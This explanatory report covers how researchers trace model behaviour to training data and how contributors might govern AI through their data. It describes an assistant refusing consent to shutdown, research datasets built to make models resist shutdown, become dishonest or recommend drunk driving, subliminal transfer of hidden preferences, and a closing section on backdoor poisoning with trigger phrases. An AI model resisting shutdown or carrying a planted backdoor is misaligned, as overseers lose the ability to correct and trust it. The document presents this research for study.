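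In a large network, the main obstacle is the Hessian, which has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 52 billion weights, it has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to a model of that size by approximating the Hessian with EK-FAC. This treats the layers as independent and describes each one with two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. They also left out some types of layer and searched only a fraction of the pretraining corpus.

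In one example, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and says it would like to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer but were about topics such as Anglican bishops and Israeli politics. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential passages included a scene in which the spaceship computer Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and a story about a man close to death in a desert.

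This fits the hypothesis that models draw on stories about AI when they play the part of an AI, but it is weak evidence because the calculation covered only pretraining and not the fine-tuning that produced the assistant. The researchers found that influence was generally spread over many passages, so a developer could not expect to fix a behaviour by deleting a few of them.

### How accurate the estimates are

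The formula's assumptions don't hold for neural networks, because developers stop training before the loss reaches its minimum and many different weight settings fit the data equally well. Grosse and colleagues therefore reinterpret their estimates as the effect of a small adjustment near the finished weights. They did not test how well that predicts real retraining.

*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes the usual test of influence estimates, the *linear datamodeling score*. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data. They add up the influence estimates of the items in each subset, then calculate the rank correlation between these totals and the models' actual behaviour.

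In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained two models, removing from the second model's data every sentence they could find with a certain property, such as a grammatical pattern or a link between two names. They kept only test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, which showed that the removed sentences mattered for those questions. Then they checked how many of the ten most influential sentences for each question were among those removed.

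The share was 86 percent for sentences like "There are few cars" but only 30 percent for sentences like "The boy hurt himself", using the best method for each property. For facts, such as which country Warsaw is the capital of, it was at most 35 percent. An ordinary keyword search scored 100 percent on the "himself" sentences but did worse than influence functions on facts.

Many of the apparent misses were still relevant. For facts from Wikipedia, 66 percent of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two names, but a model may well learn something about Paris from sentences that leave out France. The retraining results support this, since the Wikipedia model had learned roughly 660 of the facts its corpus supported and lost only 261 of them when the team removed the sentences linking the names. All of these models were small, with at most 5.6 billion training tokens, so the percentages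 may not hold for commercial models.

The formula explains one answer, while a developer usually wants to explain a tendency. *Concept Influence* (2026) lets $f$ be any behaviour that the developer can express as a smooth function of the weights. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, this finds the data behind a trait more directly than the usual choice of $f$, the loss on a test answer.

For image generators, *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) found that the top-scoring training images looked relevant and that retraining without them made a real difference. But the estimates did not accurately predict the size of that difference, which the paper describes as a problem for uses such as copyright disputes. *Diffusion Attribution Score* (2024) describes a test whose results are easier to see. Researchers remove the 1,000 highest-scoring training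 images, retrain the model, generate pictures from the same starting noise, and compare the changes with those from removing 1,000 random images.

*Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* points out that a training image's relevance may also vary between denoising steps. One photograph might affect the layout, which the generator determines early, while another might affect skin texture, and a single score per photograph would not show this difference.

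### Looking for exact matches

An approach that needs less computation is to search the training data for copied text. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) compares an OLMo model's answers with all 4.6 trillion tokens of its training data. Its index sorts every position in the data by the text that follows it, so looking up a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. The tool finds the longest passages of an answer that appear word for word in the training data, keeps those that are long and unusual, and shows up to ten documents containing each one. This takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer.

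When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, a tracing tool let the user open a matching web page and judge how reliable the page was. In a story in the style of Tolkien, the tool traced "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits.

OLMoTrace's developers warn that a match is not evidence that the document caused the output. For the answer about shutdown, a search for shared words would favour the passages about bishops and politics over the one about Hal. Exact matching also fails when text is reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. On passages of more than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method on ranking the true source highly. So a writer who finds no match can't conclude that the model learned nothing from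 her work.

### Predicting a dataset's effect before training

Developers want to know how a dataset will affect a model before they train on it. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset about business skills that made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest, which Anthropic discovered only after release.

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed checking data with *persona vectors*. To make one for flattery, a developer records the model's internal activity as it processes flattering answers and frank ones, and subtracts the second average from the first. The result, $v$, is a direction that steers the model towards flattery when added to its activity. The developer then measures how far a dataset points the same way:

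$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[h(x_i,y_i)-h(x_i,y_i')\big]\cdot\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here $h$ is the internal activity, $y_i$ is the dataset's answer to request $x_i$, and $y_i'$ is the answer the model would have given by itself. If $P$ is high, training may make the model more flattering. The developer can also calculate $P$ for each example and remove those with the highest values.

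*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning data that shifted a model further along one of these vectors, "evil", made the model express that trait more strongly. The paper measured the shift by comparing the fine-tuned model with the original, so the result can explain the change only after fine-tuning.

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test of forecasting. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and made a dataset of 5,000 examples for each. They fine-tuned four base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on one dataset at a time. For 49 of the values, they also trained separate copies on preference data. They then put the models in situations where two values conflicted, and measured how training on one value changed a model's support for the others.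 If a model acted on honesty in 60 percent of cases before training on kindness and 80 percent afterwards, it had closed half of the gap to 100 percent, so it scored 0.5.

The team tried to predict these scores from how similar the values were, using the 49 values for which it had both kinds of training. Similarity between written descriptions of the values barely predicted the scores, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The best methods, which compared the model's internal activity or gradients on examples of the values, reached 0.45. No similarity measure could have exceeded 0.89, because training on kindness can affect honesty differently from how training on honesty affects kindness.

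If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.45 means that the method picks the larger of two effects about 65 percent of the time. Using descriptions instead would give the right answer about 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A developer could use the method to decide which side effects to test for first, but would still need to run the tests.

People can struggle to tell from reading a dataset which behaviours it will cause. Ye and colleagues used automated search to create 6,575 small datasets that looked like ordinary training data but made a model do something unexpected, such as resist shutdown or recommend drunk driving. One dataset of everyday questions and answers made a model apologise repeatedly when criticised. The team showed 64 of the datasets to machine-learning researchers and asked which of eight behaviours each would cause. The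 researchers were right 63 percent of the time. Random guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time, because most of the datasets caused several of the behaviours.

A leading language model was right 86 percent of the time, but this overstates how well it identified the behaviour each dataset was designed to cause. When it missed that behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which two-thirds of the datasets also caused. When only the intended behaviour counted as correct, the model scored 57 percent and the researchers 21 percent, while guessing would score 12.5 percent. Most ordinary datasets should be easier to predict, because the search favoured surprising ones.

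### Number sequences that pass on a preference

Reading the training data does not reveal the cause of a behaviour at all in *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. In the standard experiment, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything besides numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on about 10,000 of the remaining answers, leaving out the instruction about cats. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it outputs "cat" much more often than before fine-tuning. Cloud and colleagues found the same effect when they used code or written-out reasoning instead of numbers.

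In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation that involves the same kind of vector as the persona method. The instruction to love cats adds a roughly constant vector to the teacher's internal activity. This vector makes the teacher talk about cats and also slightly changes its choice of numbers, in a way specific to that model. The student can best reproduce the numbers by learning the same vector, so it acquires the preference too. When the team removed the vector while the teacher wrote the numbers, nearly all of the effect disappeared. Preferences for animals whose vectors couldn't steer the model, including raccoons and frogs, did not transfer.

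The explanation implies that teacher and student should normally come from the same base model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that this isn't strictly necessary but makes a large difference. The paper compared students with controls trained on an unbiased model's numbers. When teacher and student were copies of one small model, 97 percent of students had a stronger preference than every control, and the typical increase among those was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their pretraining data in a different order, 19 percent of students had a stronger preference than every control, and the typical increase among those was 0.8 points.

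The effect depends on other conditions too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found it only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect also mostly vanished when the system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) differed between training and testing. One student named the wolf 50 percent of the time with the same system prompt as in training, but 13 percent with no system prompt, close to the original model's 9 percent. LoRA is not always necessary, however, since Tang and colleagues got the effect without it in a much smaller model.

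A statistical check can sometimes detect a preference in the training data that a reader can't see. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only how often each number occurred. Students in one family of models still picked up 40 to 92 percent of the preference, but those in another picked up only 5 to 36 percent. Any such check needs a comparison with data from an unbiased teacher, because *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning on neutral data also shifts animal preferences, in no consistent direction.

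Even if a synthetic dataset looks clean, a developer who trains on it therefore needs to know which teacher model wrote it, what instructions the teacher had, and whether the teacher and the model being trained share a base. The developer could examine the teacher for unwanted traits before using its output, which is easier than looking for traces of them in millions of numbers.

### What developers and outsiders can find out

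A developer with the weights, the data and spare computing power can reliably measure a dataset's effect on any behaviour it thinks to test. It can fine-tune one copy of a model with the dataset and one without, then compare them. It can't test for every behaviour, and persona vectors have the same limit because someone has to name the trait first. When nobody has a hypothesis, the developer can use influence functions to identify data that may be responsible, but it still has to confirm the result by retraining.

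An outsider can do much of this for a model such as OLMo, whose weights and data are both public. With a closed product, an outsider can't examine gradients or internal activity, or search the training data, but can still fine-tune an open model on the data in question. The result can be informative about other models, because 72 percent of the datasets that Ye and colleagues designed around one small model had their intended effect on all five of the other models they tried. Among the most surprising datasets, 53 percent did.

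Such an experiment shows what a dataset tends to do when it is the last data a model trains on. It can't show what effect the same data had among the trillions of tokens used to train ChatGPT, and it would probably miss a subliminal effect that depends on OpenAI's own base model. To learn either, an outsider needs OpenAI to run the comparison and publish the result.

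## A definition of alignment by who controls the data

OpenAI discloses that it may train on ChatGPT users' conversations, and users can opt out. But they have no good way to find out how their conversations would affect the model. Under the definition of alignment in Nick Vincent's 2023 essay, this lack of information makes ChatGPT less aligned with them, however good its answers are.

In the essay, *Plural AI Data Alignment*, Vincent defines alignment relative to a *coalition*, which can be any group of people. A system is more aligned with a coalition if its members:

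- know how the data they contribute reaches the system
- can reason about how changing that flow might affect what the system can do
- have the power to change it.

None of these conditions concerns the system's behaviour. Vincent connects them to it by assuming that people who understand what their data does, and can easily redirect it, will over time improve the systems they support and hold back the ones they don't. The definition therefore measures whether people have the means to make a system fit what they want. If they are too busy to use those means, a system could meet all three conditions and still serve them badly.

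Most other definitions start from behaviour. In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) list researchers who use "alignment" for a fit with people's wants, motives, goals or preferences, among other things. They argue that the word stays vague until someone has to collect data, when choosing which values to use means choosing whose values to use. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), OpenAI says it wants models to understand human values while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the rules and sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model within the limits set by both.

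The two approaches can give opposite results. An assistant that carried out every request perfectly would score zero on Vincent's measure if the people whose writing it learned from didn't know their writing had been used.

### Why Vincent calls the dependency "natural"

Vincent built his definition on data because AI systems already depend on it. People have to write the articles, hold the conversations and rate the answers, so they have something developers need even if no law gives them a say. He calls this a "natural" dependency and thinks it makes control over data an especially feasible way to govern AI. He accepts that public votes on AI policy could achieve the same results if voters were well informed, but someone would first have to set up the votes and make companies obey them.

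In *A Democratic Data Pipeworks* (2025), Vincent divides the data pipeline into five stages. People's knowledge and values become records, such as posts and clicks. Companies gather the records into datasets, train models on them and build the models into products. The products then change the world that the next records describe. Vincent thinks small changes early in the pipeline can matter more than large ones later. For example, a website could let each writer attach terms to a post before any company collects it.

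However, developers' dependence on contributors' data doesn't guarantee that contributors control it. In *Flywheels and Bargaining Power*, also from 2025, Vincent acknowledges that such terms work only if developers agree to honour them or the law requires it. Nobody can take back text released under an irrevocable licence. *Data Leverage* (2020), by Vincent and colleagues, calls for laws that let people delete their data or move it elsewhere. Contributors' power to refuse therefore often has to come from legislation, though developers' need for data may be natural. Synthetic data also makes that need less direct, although the models that generate it were trained on people's work.

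### Scoring a system

Vincent would score a system by the share of its contributors who pass a threshold for each condition. Suppose 1,000,000 people contribute to a chatbot. Of these, 200,000 know where their data goes, 50,000 of those can judge its effect, and 5,000 of those can redirect it cheaply. The score is

$$s = \frac{5{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.20 \times 0.25 \times 0.10 = 0.005$$

or 0.5 percent. The three factors are the share who know, the share of those who can judge, and the share of those who can redirect. The table shows what happens when one of them rises to 100 percent and the other two stay the same.

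| Change | Know | Can also judge | Can also redirect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 0.5% |
| Everyone knows where their data goes | 1,000,000 | 250,000 | 25,000 | 2.5% |
| Everyone who knows can judge | 200,000 | 200,000 | 20,000 | 2% |
| Everyone who can judge can redirect | 200,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 5% |

Making it easier to redirect data has the greatest effect here because the largest share of people drop out at that step. The figure for telling everyone is probably too high, because the 800,000 newly informed people may know less about AI than the rest. If none of them could judge the effect of their data, the score would stay at 0.5 percent.

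The score also depends on the choice of thresholds. Suppose 5,000 of the 50,000 people can redirect their data in five minutes, and 20,000 can do it in an afternoon. Raising the time limit from five minutes to an afternoon raises the score from 0.5 to 2 percent, although nobody has gained any power. Vincent agrees that the thresholds are political and calls them "governance questions". He expects technology companies to set the first ones, and academics and activists to push for changes, which he considers a decent way forward. But this lets companies write the test they have to pass. If they published the counts at several thresholds, critics could at least apply their own.

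Vincent doubts that individuals can manage their data alone, because nobody has time to decide where every record should go. He doesn't count a technically possible action as available if it is prohibitively expensive. He therefore suggests that organisations could handle data on people's behalf, but he doesn't explain how to count their members. Suppose 100,000 of the contributors who fail the test join a data union with ten expert staff. Counting every member raises the score to 10.5 percent, while counting only the staff leaves it at 0.5 percent. A reasonable rule might count members who can vote the staff out or take their data elsewhere.

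### Alignment as concentration

A single score does not show which 5,000 people pass the test. Suppose 20,000 of the million contributors are professional programmers, and 4,000 of the people who pass are programmers. The system then scores 20 percent for programmers and 0.1 percent for everyone else. Weighting the average by headcount gives 0.5 percent, while weighting the two groups equally gives 10 percent.

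Any overall score requires a choice of weights like this one, so Vincent prefers to use the scores to measure inequality. Some systems are aligned with a few individuals, some with a particular group, and some with a broad public. He thinks most systems run for profit are probably aligned with their profitable users.

He doesn't propose a formula for the inequality. Income inequality is usually measured with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. If people either have control or don't, the coefficient equals $1 - s$, or 0.995 for the chatbot. But it would also be 0.995 if the 5,000 people were spread evenly across all professions, so a list of scores by group is more informative.

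Making such a list requires matching records to people or groups. Vincent suggests doing this mainly by community, such as an online forum or a data coalition that people can join and leave. He would update the scores about once a month. He expects systems' abilities to rise and fall slowly as people move their data. If they never changed, he would suspect that contributors weren't governing much, as when one party wins every election for centuries.

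### Testing the definition on difficult cases

If a woman trains a recommendation model only on her own records, she controls all the data and the score is 100 percent. Vincent accepts that such a model is very aligned with her and probably not with society, and he sees no problem with that. It becomes a problem when the model affects other people. If a company trains a hiring tool on one manager's past decisions, and the manager controls those records, the score is still 100 percent, but job applicants have no influence over the tool. This is visible only if someone also calculates the applicants' score, which is zero because they have no data in the system.

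The definition fails in a market with a single developer, as Vincent says. Contributors could know exactly what their data does and still have nowhere else to send it. Vincent and Hecht, in *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage” Against Technology Companies?*, study the tactic of giving data to a company's competitor, which is only possible if a competitor exists. Vincent also recognises some circularity in his argument, since he wants control over data to prevent the concentration of power, but people can't gain that control if power is already concentrated.

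His later answer is that contributors should act together. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, propose that trusted organisations bargain with AI companies over permitted uses, reporting and payment. A large enough group could have some power even over a single buyer. But competition law may treat such bargaining as an illegal agreement, so they ask regulators for explicit protection. They also concede in a footnote that organised labour could become a cartel and harm markets.

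Reddit gives an example of influence without control. In 2019 OpenAI built WebText, a dataset for the language model GPT-2, from web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least 3 karma, a score based on users' votes. The voters helped choose what the model learned, though hardly any of them could have known it. Vincent compares this to a government with weird rules in its constitution. He also judges that text models in 2023 were probably quite aligned with heavy internet users. That judgment seems to conflict with his own definition, because those users were well represented in the data but didn't control it. If they had to meet all three conditions, the alignment score would probably have been close to zero.

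Wikipedia's editors are well represented in training data but may get little in return. *Data Leverage* points out that GPT-3 learned from Wikipedia and Reddit, but training it took so much computing power that the volunteers' work disproportionately benefited rich organisations. Editors could vandalise or withhold articles, but that would also harm readers and every smaller organisation that uses Wikipedia. The editors would score low under Vincent's definition, which seems right, but high under a count of whose text is in the corpus. Vincent similarly argues in *Flywheels and Bargaining Power* that collecting more public data without giving contributors any rights may improve a model but doesn't change their bargaining position.

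The definition has more trouble with people who control their data but don't benefit. Zhang and Lu argue that historical inequalities shape people's preferences, so developers shouldn't treat those preferences as neutral. They criticize systems that learn and combine preferences, but their argument also applies to choices about data. A community that has only ever had bad translation software might hand over recordings of its language for very little. Under Vincent's assumption, its members would send their data elsewhere once they saw something better, but a finished model would keep what it had already learned from the recordings.

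A group may also want to do harm. If the members of a hate forum train a model on their own posts, and all of them understand and control how it uses the posts, the model is 100 percent aligned with them by Vincent's definition. Vincent admits that being abstracted from specific harms is a weakness of the definition. *Data Leverage* warns that hate groups already plant material where search engines find few other results, and could use other data tactics. It offers no clear-cut solution, but suggests designing tools to make harmful uses more difficult. The definition correctly identifies whom the forum's model serves. But a developer deciding whether to filter the forum's posts out of another model's training data needs a separate standard of harm, because filtering would reduce the members' control but might protect everyone else.

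### Other ways to include the public

Developers can also ask people directly what they want. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts and ranked four answers to each prompt. A model that ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec agreed with the participants about 80 percent of the time. They disagreed mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. It didn't check the final proposals with the participants, and it lists legitimacy among the limitations.

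By Vincent's standard, these participants probably knew more about where their data went than most people whose posts end up in a training corpus, but they had no power over the result. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) opposes concentrating control of AI in the hands of a few, yet OpenAI made the final decision in this exercise. The constitution written with input from about 1,000 Americans had the same limitation, since it matters only if a developer chooses to use it.

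Surveys have two advantages over control of data. They can include people who have no data in the system, and they let people give reasons. A nurse can say in a survey that a chatbot should take hints of suicide more seriously. If she withholds her conversations instead, the company has less data but doesn't learn why.

An assembly also lets people change each other's minds, which most surveys don't. In a related exercise, OpenAI asked participants to rate six criteria for a good answer on a scale from −10 to 10. Participants could add their own criteria, but nobody saw what the others had added. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants community assemblies to be central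 to international AI governance.

Such an assembly could decide that nobody should build a more powerful model yet, whereas contributors could only make that model harder to build. But companies could ignore the assembly unless governments enforced its decision. Vincent and colleagues doubt that regulation alone would be enough, because AI companies have political influence and countries struggle to coordinate. They also doubt that openly released models would be enough, since the best closed models may stay ahead and profiting from any model may take a lot of capital.

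Vincent regards control of data as a complement to voting. For example, a writers' union could hold an assembly to decide how AI companies may use its members' work, then withhold new work from any company that refused the terms.

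## What happens when contributors withhold, redirect or alter their data

Vincent's definition assumes that people who control their data will use it to influence AI systems. *Data leverage* is the power people have over a system because it depends on data they supply. The paper *Data Leverage* describes three ways to use that power: withholding or deleting data (a *data strike*), giving it to a competitor (*conscious data contribution*), and supplying data meant to mislead the system (*data poisoning*).

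The argument that this gives contributors real power has five premises:

1. Models need the data that these people supply.
2. Developers can't replace it cheaply.
3. Enough contributors can act together.
4. The change in the data reaches the model.
5. Developers respond by giving the contributors something they want.

A campaign can fail at any of these points. For example, a thousand poets might agree to withdraw their poems years after the developer copied them.

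### Simulated strikes

The first experiments were on recommender systems, not text or image generators. In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated strikes by deleting the ratings of random groups of users from two public sets of film ratings, one with about 1 million ratings and the other with about 20 million. The strikers could still use the system, but it gave them a generic list of films. When 30 percent of users went on strike, the system trained on the smaller set lost 50 percent of the benefit of personal recommendations, and the one trained on the larger set lost 37 percent.

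Much of that loss fell on the strikers themselves. Users who kept their data in the system lost 25 percent of the benefit on the smaller dataset but only 4 percent on the larger one, where it took a strike by 77 percent of users to harm them as much. These results are discouraging for a strike against ChatGPT, because people who opt out of training still get answers from the same model as everyone else, so only the loss to other users would apply, and ChatGPT's training data is vastly larger than either dataset.

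Boycotts did far more damage than withholding data. On the smaller dataset, a measure of successful recommendations fell from 77.4 to 53.9 percent when 30 percent of users left, but only to 76.7 percent when the same number stayed and withheld their data. Vincent and colleagues point out that even small differences in recommendations can be worth a lot of money.

Groups with unusual tastes had more effect on people like themselves. When half of the users under 18 went on strike, recommendations for the other half worsened about nine times as much as those for older users, although both changes were well under 1 percent.

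A simple formula shows why size protects developers. Suppose that the part of a model's loss that more data can reduce is proportional to $D^{-0.3}$, where $D$ is the amount of training data and the exponent is only illustrative. If contributors withhold an amount $w$ of typical data, that part of the loss grows by a factor of

$$\left(1-\frac{w}{D}\right)^{-0.3}$$

Withholding 1 percent of the data raises it by 0.3 percent, and withholding half raises it by 23 percent.

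In a March 2026 guide to data strikes, Vincent accepts that larger training sets have made it harder than ever to damage a model's general abilities. He thinks contributors' leverage has moved to scarce data, especially evaluation data, in fields where a contributor may be one of only ten real experts. That is plausible, since each record counts for more in a small set. But companies often have to hire such experts to write and check tests, so the experts' power looks more like ordinary bargaining over pay than anything new.

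### Websites that turn crawlers away

Most people whose writing ends up in a pretraining corpus have no account to delete. A website's owner can edit *robots.txt*, a file listing which parts of the site may be visited by *crawlers*, the programs that copy web pages. Crawlers can ignore the file, but *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) cites tests in which those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl all obeyed it.

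Website owners have a reason to refuse AI companies' crawlers, which fetch many pages for each visitor the companies send back. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) cites mid-2025 figures from the network company Cloudflare, in which Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for each visitor Google sent back. OpenAI's crawler fetched 1,700 pages per visitor, and Anthropic's fetched 73,000.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined 14,000 web domains that supplied text to three open corpora. Between mid-2023 and April 2024, the share of text from sites that fully blocked at least one AI-related crawler rose from about 1 percent to between 5 and 7 percent. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) is the most recent count and covers 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech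 Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany.

| Source | Date | What it counted | Share that opts out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | April 2024 | Text in three corpora | 5–7% |
| Longpre and colleagues | April 2024 | Text from the largest sources | 20–33% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | Autumn 2025 | The million most visited sites (OpenAI's crawler only) | 10.6% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | Autumn 2025 | The thousand most visited sites (OpenAI's crawler only) | 25.2% |
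| Lawenda | October 2026 | All listed sites in five countries | 0.7–3.8% |

The rows show that large, professionally run sites block AI crawlers far more often than small ones. Because the rows count different things, they aren't evidence that blocking has declined. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) cites research that found that blocking surged at first and then grew more slowly, and that a small but growing number of sites invite AI crawlers.

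Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured how respecting websites' refusals to be crawled affects a model's performance. They took a corpus of educational web pages and removed every document whose site blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025, which cut the text by 8 percent. They then trained models of 1.5 billion parameters from scratch. The average score on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning was 42.5 percent with the full corpus and 42.8 percent with the reduced one. When they removed another 1,158 news publishers, the average was 42.6 percent. Other sites republish news articles or report the same facts, so the model could still learn those facts.

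The result was different in medicine. When the team added the blocked medical sites back late in a longer training run, the score on a biomedical test rose from 61.4 to 63.0 percent, and the score on questions about public health and science rose from 44.5 to 46.9. The gains were modest and the models small, but the results fit Vincent's view that specialised data gives more leverage. Although models need web text in general, they hardly need any particular newspaper.

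Withholding data can also make a model worse in ways that hurt its users more than its developer. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55 percent of news outlets with a record of accurate reporting blocked OpenAI's crawler, compared with 4 percent of the least accurate. In an open corpus built from Common Crawl, the share of text from highly accurate outlets fell from 0.46 percent in the 2020 release to 0.26 percent in the 2025 release, while the share of hyperpartisan text grew.

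### Copies and substitutes

Common Crawl obeys robots.txt when it visits a page, but a later refusal doesn't remove the copy it already made. In one corpus of educational pages, more than 20 percent of the text Common Crawl had collected before 2024 came from sites that by 2025 blocked it from those pages. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined the websites behind CommonPool, a set of captioned images drawn from Common Crawl, and found 353,000 robots.txt files that named Common Crawl's own crawler. The researchers suspect that the owners added these rules after the crawler had visited.

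Old copies don't cover new events, but developers can buy a licence for material that does. They can also generate text, as the K2 team did for most of its pretraining data. Vincent expects companies to rely more on licensed, private and synthetic data, and argues that this shifts leverage towards whatever data remains scarce. That may be right, but the leverage would then move to different people. For example, a hospital with unpublished records may gain while someone who has written a cookery blog for ten years gets nothing.

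### Why so few leave

Many of the opt-outs Lawenda counted may not be decisions by site owners. Platforms and hosting companies often write robots.txt for their customers, and their defaults produced between 15 and 78 percent of the opt-outs, depending on the country. On platforms that set the opt-out by default, 60 to 95 percent of sites had one, compared with at most 2.1 percent where owners had to switch it on themselves. A single company can therefore organise a larger withdrawal than thousands of separate owners are likely to, but a default opt-out is little evidence of what those owners want.

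Even owners who have refused AI companies before may not refuse when it costs them something. Google's AI Overviews are generated answers that appear above the search results and link to their sources. Until 2026 a site could stay out of them only by giving up search traffic. After an order from the British competition authority, Google offered every site a way out with no penalty in ordinary search, starting on 31 August. Liu (2026), in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*, studied 14,871 sites that already blocked AI crawlers and found that more than 99.5 percent were still appearing as sources a week later. There was no sign of departures by mid-November either. (Only the owner can see the setting, so Liu inferred departures from the citations.)

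Sites might stay even if they resent the arrangement. Suppose ten sites would each get 100 clicks on a subject without an AI Overview. In two experiments that Liu cites, an overview cut clicks by about 40 percent, which would leave each site with 60. A site that leaves alone loses its link in the overview and might get 50. If all ten left and the overview disappeared, each would get 100 again. So each site does better by staying unless it can count on the others to leave.

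Contributors can withhold data from training more easily than from search because training brings them few or no visitors. Liu cites a 2026 study in which news sites fell in traffic rankings when they blocked OpenAI's search crawler but not when they blocked its training crawler. However, withholding training data has only a weak effect.

### Giving data to a competitor

Vincent and Hecht proposed conscious data contribution partly because strikers often damage their own service. The formula above gives another reason. Suppose an established company has 1,000 units of data and a small rival has 10, and a group moves its 10 units from the company to the rival. The company's reducible loss rises by 0.3 percent, while the rival's falls by 19 percent. However, better data doesn't give the rival money, computing power or customers, and *Data Leverage* warns that the larger company may never be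 affected by the competition.

A campaign called QuitGPT, which urged people to leave ChatGPT in early 2026, claimed 1.5 million participants in March. Vincent thinks switching has become easy because a chat history is mostly text that a user can export. But he also advises people to opt out of training with every company until the companies are more open about how they use the data. Someone who switches and opts out moves their subscription to another company but gives it very little training data, so the switch is a boycott in the ordinary sense.

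### Coordinated signals

Altering data can work with far fewer people. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, worked out how large a group has to be. Suppose a company trains a classifier, and a share $\alpha$ of the training examples comes from members of a collective. Each member adds the same signal to their example, such as an unusual turn of phrase in a CV, and pairs it with the same target label. Let $\xi$ be the probability that an ordinary example already contains the signal. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of the field, gives the main result:

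$$S(\alpha) \ge 1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\xi$$

$S(\alpha)$ is the probability that the trained classifier gives the target label to a new example with the signal. The reasoning is that the classifier assigns the majority label among the training examples that contain the signal. The collective supplies a share $\alpha$ of the data, all with the signal, while everyone else's examples with the signal make up only $(1-\alpha)\xi$ of the data.

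If one ordinary example in 10,000 contains the signal, a collective that supplies one example in 1,000 succeeds at least 90 percent of the time. If one in 100 contains it, the collective must supply about 9 percent of the data for the same guarantee. The basic proof assumes that the classifier is the best possible one for its data, but extensions relax this assumption. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Soziale Grundlagen der Informatik*, experiments with language models on freelancers' CVs confirmed that success grows rapidly with the share of workers who take part.

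*Sync or Sink* (2025) found that a collective has less effect when its members make mistakes in following instructions, particularly mistakes in the labels, so an organiser may do better with a small, careful group than with a large, careless one. Even a successful signal gives the group control only over inputs that contain it. Freelancers could use one to get their own CVs in front of employers, but it wouldn't make the classifier fairer to anyone else.

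Some evidence from text generators suggests that a group of contributors can change how a model treats a whole subject. *Small edits, large models* (2026) reports that advocates' edits to Wikipedia shift language models' values on animal welfare. Three methods, including fine-tuning with and without the material, indicated that the effect did not spill over to unrelated topics. The edits reached the models easily because Wikipedia is a standard part of training corpora.

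### Why 250 documents can be enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reports that a very small amount of planted text can change a model's behavior. The researchers pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. At every size, about 250 planted documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish when a prompt contained a chosen trigger phrase. If each document had 1,000 tokens, that would be about one training token in a million for the largest model. The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning.

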